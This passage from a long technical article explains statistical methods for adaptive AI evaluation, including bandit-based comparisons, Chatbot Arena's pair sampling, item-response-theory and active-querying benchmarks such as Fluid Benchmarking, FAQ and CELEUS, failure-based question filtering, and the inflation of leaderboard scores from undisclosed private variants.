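3. Add up the resulting z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of batches.

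Earlier results determine how the algorithm splits a batch, but they do not affect the random variation in the runs within it. If the systems are equally good, each batch's z-score is therefore approximately standard normal regardless of earlier results, and so is the scaled sum of the z-scores.

Suppose configuration A succeeds in 28 of its first 50 runs and 48 of the next 90, while B succeeds in 22 of 50 and 4 of 10. The first batch has a gap of 12 points with a standard error of 10, and the second has a gap of 13.3 points with a standard error of 16.7. The z-scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and dividing their sum by √2 gives a combined z-score of 1.41. Pooling all the runs gives 1.42. The two methods will not always agree so closely. For a given true gap, the batchwise z-score in this design is on average about 13% smaller than the pooled one, so the batchwise method needs about 31% more runs for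 the same power.

The method requires every option to get a reasonable number of runs in every batch. It also assumes that both options have the same score variance, which is roughly true when their success rates are close. But it tolerates changes between batches that affect both options equally, such as a language model judge becoming stricter after an update. The other methods that Zhang and colleagues tested have no guarantee in that case.

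A second approach uses inverse-probability weighting, which divides each result by the algorithm's probability of choosing the configuration that produced it. Suppose the algorithm had a 10% chance of using a configuration on a run. A success with that configuration counts as 10, and a failure or a run that used another configuration counts as 0. If the configuration's true success rate is 50%, the run has a 5% chance of counting as 10, so its expected value is 0.5, which equals the true rate. But a few very large values then dominate the average, and its distribution can have heavy tails.

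The augmented version reduces this variation by starting from a prediction. Let $\hat m$ be the configuration's success rate on earlier runs, $\pi_t$ the probability of using it on run $t$, and $R_t$ the score. Each run then contributes

$$Y_t = \hat m + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{configuration used}\}}{\pi_t}\,(R_t - \hat m) .$$

With $\hat m = 0.5$ and a 10% chance of use, a success counts as 5.5, a failure as −4.5 and an unused run as 0.5. The expected value is still 0.5, but the variance falls from 4.75 to 2.5. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias $Y_t$, because $\hat m$ uses only earlier runs.

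The variance of $Y_t$ still depends on $\pi_t$, which depends on early luck. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, solved this by weighting the terms adaptively. A common choice is a weight of $\sqrt{\pi_t}$, which gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_t \sqrt{\pi_t}\,Y_t}{\sum_t \sqrt{\pi_t}} .$$

Since the variance of $Y_t$ is about $\sigma^2/\pi_t$, the variance of $\sqrt{\pi_t}\,Y_t$ is about $\sigma^2$ on every run. The total variance no longer depends on which option led, and the central limit theorem applies even when the options are tied.

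The evaluator must have recorded every selection probability, and none may be zero or approach zero too quickly. This excludes UCB rules, which always pick the option with the highest total and so give every other option a probability of zero. The method is also approximate in small samples. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it produced too many false positives with fewer than about 300 runs, where the batchwise test was more reliable. With 500 or more runs, it kept its nominal error rate and had slightly more power than the batchwise test, as long as success rates did not drift.

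Confidence sequences are valid at whatever run count the algorithm produces, so they require neither batches nor recorded probabilities. Zhang and colleagues included a bound of this type in their comparison. For two configurations with 500 runs each and success rates near 50%, it gives intervals of ±8.6 points, compared with ±4.4 for ordinary confidence intervals. Their test declared a difference only if the intervals did not overlap, which requires a gap of about 17 points rather than the 6.2 an ordinary test requires, and it had very low power in their simulations. Applying a sharper confidence sequence directly to the difference in success rates would avoid part of this loss.

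### How Chatbot Arena chooses pairs

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs, so the site has to decide which pairs to show most often. Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described an adaptive rule in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Let $n_a$ be the number of votes on pair $a$ so far, and $\hat\sigma_a$ the estimated standard deviation that determines the error in the pair's win rate. The probability of showing the pair next is proportional to

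$$\frac{\hat\sigma_a}{\sqrt{n_a}} - \frac{\hat\sigma_a}{\sqrt{n_a + 1}} ,$$

which is the amount by which one more vote should reduce the standard error.

Unlike a bandit algorithm, this rule is designed to improve precision and gives a model no extra votes for winning. For large $n_a$, the expression is close to $\hat\sigma_a/(2n_a^{3/2})$. If two pairs have the same $\hat\sigma_a$ and one has four times as many votes, the site shows that pair about one eighth as often. An imbalance in vote counts therefore tends to correct itself, whereas under Thompson sampling early luck can make it persist. The counts should settle near predictable values, which stability requires.

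The leaderboard turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model with strength $\xi_i$ beats one with strength $\xi_j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{\xi_j-\xi_i})$. The published method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so that the fit estimates the scores that would result if every pair were equally common. Without the weights, the scores would depend on how often the site showed each pair, because some models do better against particular opponents than their overall strength implies. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weighted and unweighted fits would estimate the same scores.

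Chiang, Zheng and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a "sandwich" standard error, which estimates the spread of the weighted contributions from the data without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The intervals therefore account for the unequal sampling and the weights, but they do not separately adjust for the influence of earlier votes on later sampling probabilities. For the same reason as with stable bandit algorithms, this omission should matter little with many votes if the sampling probabilities settle down and the weights use the actual probabilities. It could matter for a newly added model, which has few votes and whose sampling probabilities are still changing quickly.

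## Test questions chosen by models' answers, 2020 to 2026

To measure a model with fewer questions, an adaptive test picks each question based on the model's previous answers. Benchmark builders can also run existing models on a draft and keep the questions those models fail. Both practices change the mix of questions, so the raw percentage of right answers no longer estimates accuracy on the original set.

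### Matching questions to ability

Running a large benchmark on every version of a model is expensive. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on reducing the cost, a field that has grown rapidly since 2024. One approach comes from computerised exams, which give harder questions to candidates who are doing well, because another easy question reveals little about someone who gets nearly all of them right.

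Item response theory makes this precise. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}} .$$

Here $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. The item's Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow down the ability estimate:

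$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With $a_j = 1$, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability adds 0.25 to that total and a question three units harder adds 0.045, so one well-matched question provides more information than five of the harder ones.

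Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this rule to language models. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 models, then tested a new model as follows.

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Ask the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Repeat until the model has answered a preset number of items, then report the ability estimate instead of a percentage.

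The study followed six models on six benchmarks during training, using 61 to 94 saved checkpoints per model. On MMLU, the method used one fiftieth of the items, yet it predicted rankings better than random sampling and its scores fluctuated less. The table compares the method with earlier ones that used the same number of items. Rank distance is the average gap between a model's actual rank on one benchmark and the rank predicted from another benchmark of the same skill. Total variation is how far the score moves up and down during training relative to its net change, so a steadily rising curve has a value of about 1.

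| Items per benchmark | Rank distance: earlier method | Rank distance: Fluid | Total variation: earlier method | Total variation: Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the response model and the smoother curves to the choice of items. Neither prediction quality nor curve smoothness shows whether a confidence interval around the ability estimate would have its stated coverage.

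### When ability estimates stay normal

An ordinary interval requires the ability estimate to be roughly normal even though earlier answers determined the items. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_j a_j\,\bigl(u_j - P_j(\theta)\bigr) = 0 ,$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the true ability, each term has an expected value of zero whichever item the rule picks, and its variance equals the item's information. As with bandit algorithms, the normal approximation holds if the accumulated variance becomes predictable. This happens when the chosen difficulties close in on the model's ability, because each item then contributes close to $a_j^2/4$.

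In 2009 the statisticians Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proved that under the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination, choosing the most informative item gives an ability estimate that converges to the true value and is approximately normal in large samples. For the two-parameter model they had to modify the selection rule, and they gave examples in which the estimate from the unmodified rule does not converge to the true ability.

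A highly discriminating item is informative only near its own difficulty. If the current ability estimate is one unit too low, an item with $a_j = 10$ and difficulty equal to that estimate has information of 25 at the estimate but only 0.0045 at the true ability. Fluid Benchmarking uses the two-parameter model with the unmodified rule. A benchmark also has a finite number of items, so large-sample theory holds at best approximately.

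These results assume that the response model is correct, that the item parameters are known, that a model's answers are independent given its ability, and that there are many items near every ability level.

### When the response model is wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and a new model gets 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones right. The model's true score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. The response model, fitted to older models, assigns a difficulty of 0 to the easy items and 2 to the hard ones, with a discrimination of 1 for all. Under these settings, a model that gets 90% of the easy items right should get 55% of the hard ones right, so no single ability value fits the new model.

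Random sampling still gives the right total. In the Rasch model, the fitted ability always reproduces the observed number of right answers, so a random sample with the same mix of questions as the benchmark gives a predicted score of about 76%.

The information rule selects the questions whose difficulty is nearest the current ability estimate. When the estimate is above 1, the rule selects hard questions, the new model does worse than predicted, and the estimate falls. When the estimate is below 1, the rule selects easy questions, the model does better than predicted, and the estimate rises. The estimate therefore stays near 1, which corresponds to a predicted score of 64%. After 200 questions, the response model implies a standard error of about 3 points, but the actual error is 12 points. More questions of the same two kinds would shrink the standard error without reducing the actual error.

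A real benchmark has many levels of difficulty, so its error would probably be less extreme. But adaptive selection still makes the score depend on a response model, which random sampling does not need. The risk of error is greatest for AI models unlike those used to fit the response model. Ling and colleagues note that methods based on past results may lose their advantage when new models differ greatly from old ones, and that random sampling can then remain competitive.

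### Undoing the unequal sampling

Inverse-probability weighting can correct the mix of questions without a response model. Suppose an evaluator spends half the queries on the 200 hard items, choosing at random within each group. The raw score is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. Each easy item has a probability of 0.5/800 per query, compared with 1/1,000 under uniform sampling, so its answers get a weight of 1.6. Hard items get a weight of 0.4. The weighted score is

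$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 20\% = 76\% .$$

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. An estimate from one query has a variance of 0.59 under this design and 0.18 under uniform sampling, so the evaluator needs 3.2 times as many queries for the same precision. Asking more hard questions is wasteful here because the easy questions account for most of the score.

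Small selection probabilities make the problem much worse. If only 2% of queries go to easy items, each easy answer gets a weight of 40. With 100 queries, each right answer to an easy question adds 40 points to the weighted score, so the score lands near 4%, 44%, 84% or 124%. The average over many repetitions is still 76%. In about 16% of them, however, the model gets no easy question right. The evaluator then reports about 4% with an estimated standard error of less than 1 point, because the sample contains none of the large values. If the selection probabilities keep shrinking as the test grows, a few rare answers can dominate the total at any sample size, and the central limit theorem fails.

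Weighting cannot repair Fluid Benchmarking's scores, because its rule, like a UCB rule, gives every option but one a selection probability of zero.

### Predicting most answers and checking some

In 2024 Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès introduced active statistical inference, which combines weighting with predictions. Items arrive in a fixed order, and the evaluator randomly decides whether to obtain each item's true result, with a higher probability where the prediction is uncertain. The method uses predictions for every item and corrects their errors with the weighted true results.

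*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) adapted this idea to benchmarks, where the evaluator can choose any question at any time. Its method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), uses a table of past models' right and wrong answers to describe each model and each question by a short list of numbers. It predicts a model's success on a question from how well their lists match. A new model starts with the average of past models' lists. Each round then has four steps.

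1. Calculate a selection probability for every question. Early rounds favour questions that should reveal most about the new model's profile, and later rounds favour those with the least certain answers.
2. Mix in a small share of uniform sampling, typically 5%, so that no question's weight can exceed 20.
3. Draw a question and record whether the model answers it correctly.
4. Add the result to the estimate and update the model's profile.

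If the method draws question $I$ with probability $q_t(I)$, that round's contribution is

$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j + \frac{z_I - \hat p_I}{N\,q_t(I)} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat p_j$ the predicted chance of success on question $j$, and $z_I$ the actual result. As in the augmented weighting for bandit data, the second term corrects the predicted score in the first, so poor predictions add noise but no bias. The final estimate is the average over all rounds.

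Wu and colleagues prove that this average is approximately normal when the number of queries is large and fixed. They assume that the average variance of the contributions settles at a fixed value, similar to the stability condition on run counts in a bandit experiment. They consider this plausible because the model's profile and the selection probabilities that depend on it should settle as answers accumulate.

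In the example benchmark, nearly all the savings come from the predictions. If the method predicts 90% for each easy question and 20% for each hard one, the variance per query under uniform sampling falls from 0.182 to 0.104, which reduces the number of queries needed by 43%. The best selection rule, which samples questions with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$, lowers the variance only to 0.102. Unequal sampling helps more when the predictions are nearly certain for some questions and uncertain for others.

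Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 2,200 models that were newer than the ones in its table. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, FAQ's intervals after 1,500 queries were as narrow as 7,515 uniformly chosen queries would have given. The gain over uniform sampling was four- to fivefold across budgets and on a second collection of benchmarks, and coverage was close to 95%. FAQ kept a small advantage over the best alternative at most budgets when only 0.1% of the historical table was available. Borrowing history from MMLU-Pro for a benchmark that had none gave gains of at most 1.32-fold.

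Seemingly harmless changes can break the guarantee. FAQ can select the same question twice, which looks wasteful. When Wu and colleagues removed each question after it was used but kept the original formula, coverage fell substantially at medium and large budgets because the weights no longer matched the actual selection probabilities.

FAQ estimates the score a model would get on the complete benchmark. An evaluator making a claim about a wider population of questions also has to include the benchmark's own standard error, which is 1.4 points in the 1,000-item example and does not shrink with more queries.

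FAQ also saves less when comparing models than when scoring each one, because it gives each model its own questions and so loses most of the benefit of pairing. By Wang's rule of thumb, this raises the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 1.4, so a fivefold saving on each score becomes only about a 2.5-fold saving on the difference.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An evaluator using FAQ might want to stop once the interval is narrow enough or excludes a competitor's score, but FAQ's guarantee holds only at a number of queries fixed in advance. A standard inequality valid at any sample size would be a simple correction, but it is too conservative to use. Wu and colleagues calculated that it would give an interval of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 queries.

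*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that uses confidence sequences, which stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops. A small language model first helps to predict the target model's score on every item. The method then draws ungraded items at random, favouring those whose predictions look least reliable, and combines known results, predictions and a weighted correction into an unbiased signal. For each candidate value of the score, it runs a betting game like those described earlier, in which wealth grows when the signals contradict that value. The interval contains every value for which wealth has never reached a set limit. Testing stops when the interval is 5 points wide.

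On MMLU questions, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 graded answers to reach that width, compared with 8,144 for a standard anytime-valid method with uniform sampling. Across three datasets, it needed 54% to 62% fewer answers than the standard method. However, a test with the number of random questions fixed in advance needs at most 1,537 answers for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, about half of CELEUS's median on MMLU.

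It also reduces only the amount of grading, because the target model must first answer every question in the pool. This is useful when human experts do the grading. FAQ instead reduces the number of questions the model has to answer.

Unlike FAQ, CELEUS includes an allowance for the wider population of questions. The allowance is ±0.4 points for the 115,700 questions in its MMLU pool, but would be ±6.6 points for a 500-item benchmark. With fewer than about 3,500 items, the interval would stay wider than 5 points even if the evaluator graded every item.

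CELEUS's guarantee covers its interval at any stopping time. Its point estimate is unbiased at a fixed number of items but may be biased if the results determine when testing stops. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups similar questions using the answers collected so far, then calculates intervals from the same answers as if the groups had been fixed, so its guarantee can fail. In a simulation designed to test this weakness, its final 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

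In July 2026 Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined FAQ's predictions with confidence sequences. They too run a betting game against each candidate score $m$. One version multiplies the wealth after each answer by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,(\phi_t - m),$$

where $\phi_t$ is FAQ's contribution from that round and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. Another compares how probable the answers are under the predictions and under the closest set of probabilities that averages to $m$. The querying rule looks at the two ends of the current interval and picks questions that should build evidence quickly against both.

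Small selection probabilities slow this method down as well. A bet must never be able to make the wealth negative, so the largest possible weight limits the size of the bet. When testing a candidate score of 76%, the upper limit on $\lambda_t$ is 0.57 under uniform sampling, but it falls to 0.05 if some question's selection probability is only 5% of what it would be under uniform sampling. In tests on 500 questions with simulated answers, no querying rule was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

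The theory gives coverage at any stopping time, but the program Hsu and Shekhar ran tests only a grid of candidate scores. They warn that this version is not valid in general, because the true score may lie between grid points. A benchmark of 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so testing all of them would solve the problem for the score on that benchmark. In the experiments with predicted answers, most settings reached the intended coverage, but each result came from 16 runs, too few to tell 95% coverage from 85%.

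### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark builders often use models' answers to make a test harder. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 benchmark of textual reasoning, people wrote questions until a current model got one wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. The benchmark then measures accuracy on questions that particular models got wrong, and this filter affects some models more than others.

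Suppose a model's chance of success varies from item to item, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that its average score is 50%. A builder runs the model once and keeps the items it fails. Its recorded score on the kept items is 0%. If the builder runs it again on those items, its expected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{E}[1-p]} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = 33\% ,$$

where $p$ is its chance of success on an item. The rise from 0% to 33% is regression to the mean. Some of the original failures were bad luck, and the bad luck does not repeat.

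A different model with the same 50% average would also score 33% if exactly the same items were hard for it, but 50% if its strengths were unrelated to the first model's. The filter therefore lowers the first model's score through both bad luck and that model's own weak spots, and a fresh run removes only the effect of luck. Later models share only some of those weak spots, so they can score higher without being better.

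### A filter that missed stronger models

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a filter to remove a flaw from a benchmark of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. Many options are complete legal statements, so someone who knows the law can sometimes recognise the correct one without seeing the question. In one item, about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is to make "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various".

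Ovcharov showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each item, in eight random orders, and removed any item it answered correctly at least five times. Haiku was right on 38.3% of these attempts, compared with 25% by chance. It scored 20.4% on the 8,128 items that remained. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly from the options alone.

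Some of the scores above chance reflect habit. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2% because it chose option A on 92% of items and A was right on 29% of them. For each model, Ovcharov calculated the score that its preferred positions alone would earn, and subtracted it. Of eighteen models not used in the filter, four kept a sizeable excess:

- GPT-5.6, 26.5 points;
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24.0 points;
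- GPT-5.4, 10.5 points;
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.1 points.

The other fourteen had an excess of at most 3.1 points. Haiku scored 4.3 points lower than expected from its answering habits, because the filter had removed the items it had guessed correctly.

Memorisation is a possible explanation, since the questions and answers had been public since July 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither was better at guessing those items than the others. This makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

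The filter did find a real flaw. With the question hidden, all but one of the twelve outside models in the main experiment scored between 52% and 79% on the removed items. Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's also tended to lose more from the filter, as expected if it penalises shared weaknesses. But among the eleven models that appeared to read the options, the correlation was 0.58, just short of significance at the 5% level.

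### A milder filter

In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and removed only those that all seven answered correctly, which left 1,696. To check whether this filter distorted comparisons, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh on the selected questions. Mid-field models scored within 3 points of the other six models' average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection has little transfer bias for such models.

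That comparison mixes the filter's effect with differences in ability. A more direct measure compares each model's score on questions chosen using only the other six models' answers with its score on the final benchmark. The final benchmark contains all of those questions plus the ones that only the model being scored failed, so that model got every added question wrong.

| Model | Questions only it failed | Score when left out of the filter | Score on final benchmark | Penalty |
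|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 17 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 points |
| gemma-4-31B | 63 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97 | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 points |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 53 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 191 | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 points |

The penalties are modest but large enough to change a close comparison. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not among the seven models, scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B. On the filtered benchmark both scored 59.0%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking survived, but gemma-4-31B lost its lead, and the filter's penalty on it would produce a change of roughly that size. The filter removed questions that all seven models had answered correctly, and Qwen3.8-27B had got about 5% of those wrong.

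The two studies contrast partly because their filters differed in strictness and partly because they had different purposes. OpenTWBench's filter needed only to keep models in roughly the right order, and it removed a question only if seven models agreed. Ovcharov's filter was meant to establish that nobody could answer the questions from the options alone. One model's failure to do so is poor evidence of that, because a stronger model may use cues that the first one did not. A filter can therefore preserve broad rankings among models similar to those it used, even though the remaining questions are neither free of the flaw nor hard for stronger models.

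OpenTWBench's difficulty level also soon became outdated. Huang and colleagues fixed their seven filter models on 24 August 2026, and those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the final benchmark. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, with the best at 91.6%. Huang and colleagues published each question's difficulty and the list of filter models, so others can repeat the selection with newer models. With every model's individual answers, readers could also score each filter model on the questions that would be chosen without it, and compare that with an outside model's score on the same questions.

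## Undisclosed variants on public leaderboards, 2025 to 2026

Developers often have several candidate versions of a new model, and some public leaderboards will score them all privately. If a developer releases only the highest-scoring version, readers see one score with an ordinary error bar. The size of the winner's curse depends on how many versions the developer tried, which readers usually cannot find out. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes.

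### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team found many unreleased models under code names in votes sampled from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Developers received the results privately and did not have to publish them.

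To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated votes for a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score. They report in their summary of findings that 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text that 20 variants raise it by about 50. These figures cannot both come from the same simulation, because the expected maximum grows with the number of variants. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another should win 57% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

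They also tested this on the live leaderboard in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11 points. The difference between the scores therefore has a standard error of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable (p is about 0.27). But a developer who can drop the lower score still benefits, because the higher score of two identical copies is 6 points too high on average.

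Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

### Arena's reply

The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, rejected most of these conclusions in a published reply. It called the 100-point figure an artefact, saying that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people prefer.

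Arena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the earlier text had not made the point clear.

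Singh and colleagues seem to have revised their paper in response. The current version includes the intervals that Arena said were missing and describes a simulation built from sampled votes. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$. The best of $k$ variants then exceeds the family's average by

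$$\mathrm{E}[M_k]\,\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

on average, where $\mathrm{E}[M_k]$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal errors. Luck accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this, and the rest is real. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation of 27 points. With a standard error of 11 points, as in the live test, about 8 of the 50 points would be luck. The other 42 would come from picking a version that Arena's visitors really do prefer.

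New votes remove only the part of a score that is due to luck. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point overstatement at 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points at 5,000 votes and about 1 point at 30,000. If it scores the released model on new votes alone, the overstatement disappears at once.

The real part of the gain raises a question of fairness. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models were weaker on average than a rival's could still rank higher by picking its best variant while the rival submitted only one. They recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena responded that every developer has the same opportunity.

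Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This departs from the precision-based sampling rule described earlier and makes a model's vote count depend on its score.

### What Arena changed

New votes do not help if the released model is not the one that Arena tested. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version.

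Arena has since tightened its rules on this. Its policy, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs from the tested one, or if the model is not public within two weeks of the score's release.

Arena still explicitly allows developers to test multiple variants privately. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises to mark a tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In its earlier reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to use such a label only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. Private testing is also common, with LMArena reporting more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models in *Celebrating Community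 Impact*.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

People outside the company cannot apply the usual correction for picking the best of $k$ scores, because neither $k$ nor the correlation between the variants' errors is public. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, September 2026) instead calculates how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being significant.

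Suppose a developer privately scores $k$ sibling models, submits the best, and claims to beat a fixed competitor. The null hypothesis is that none of the siblings is truly better than the competitor. Chance produces large leads most often when every sibling is exactly as good as the competitor, so Yang and Chen calculate the threshold for that case.

Measure each score's error in standard errors. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between two siblings' errors and $\rho_b$ the correlation between a sibling's error and the competitor's. Sibling $v$'s lead over the competitor is then

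$$D_v = G + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\;\varepsilon_v ,$$

where the $\varepsilon_v$ are independent standard normals. The term $G$ is common to all the siblings. It is normal with variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$ and includes the competitor's own luck.

For a given $G$, the leads vary independently. One of them stays below $m$ with probability $q(G) = \Phi\big((m-G)/\sqrt{1-\rho_w}\big)$, and all $k$ do so with probability $q(G)^k$. Averaging over $G$ gives the chance that the largest lead, $M$, exceeds $m$:

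$$P(M > m) = 1 - \mathrm{E}\big[q(G)^k\big].$$

Dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{2(1-\rho_b)}$, the standard deviation of a lead, gives a z-score. If $\rho_w = \rho_b$, the thresholds are Dunnett's thresholds for comparing several treatments with one control. If $\rho_w = 1$, the siblings always get the same score, so extra tries make no difference.

The table shows the threshold for 27 variants, the number Meta tested on Arena, in a one-sided 5% test with $\rho_b = 0.5$. The last column gives that threshold as a lead on the 500-item benchmark from the earlier examples, where the paired standard error is 2.0 points.

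| Correlation between siblings | Threshold for z | Independent tries with the same threshold | Lead needed on 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 5.5 points |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 5.4 points |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 5.1 points |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 4.6 points |

A single variant chosen in advance would need a z-score of 1.645, or a lead of 3.3 points. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the 27 tries without adjusting for correlation, would require 2.90, or 5.8 points. Because the variants are correlated, the 27 tries are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, but the required lead is still well above 3.3 points.

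Yang and Chen present the result for each claim as a sensitivity curve, which gives the largest $k$ at which the lead remains significant for each assumed value of $\rho_w$. The assumed value must be no higher than the correlation between any pair of siblings. An average can be too high, because a family of near-copies with one unusual member has a high average correlation, even though the unusual member gives the developer a nearly independent extra try.

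### How alike sibling models are

Sibling models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, but their leaderboard scores can be much less correlated than this suggests. Yang and Chen fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in five slightly different ways and tested the resulting models on MMLU and GSM8K. The typical correlation between two siblings was about 0.9 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which a leaderboard would use to rank them.

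The difference comes from the sizes of the benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K has 1,319, so MMLU dominates the pooled figure. But a benchmark's contribution to the sampling variance of the average score is inversely proportional to its number of questions, so GSM8K accounts for 91% of that variance. The siblings' correlation was 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by their shares of the variance gives about 0.45, close to the measured figure.

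The correlation is 0.46 if new questions come from the same 57 MMLU subjects. If the subjects could also have been different, MMLU accounts for most of the variance, and the correlation rises to 0.92.

The correlation also depends on the training method. Four families trained on example answers, with either a memory-saving method or full fine-tuning, had typical correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 for the average score. A family trained to prefer one answer over another had a correlation of 0.81, because that training changed the model very little. In twelve families of public models, the lowest correlation within a family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. Nobody outside the large companies has measured their private variants.

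On Arena, the correlation should be near zero because different voters judge each variant on different prompts. Yang and Chen found it to be near zero in a public set of 135,632 votes. Extra variants therefore inflate the best score more on Arena than on a fixed set of questions.

### An audit of 394 claims

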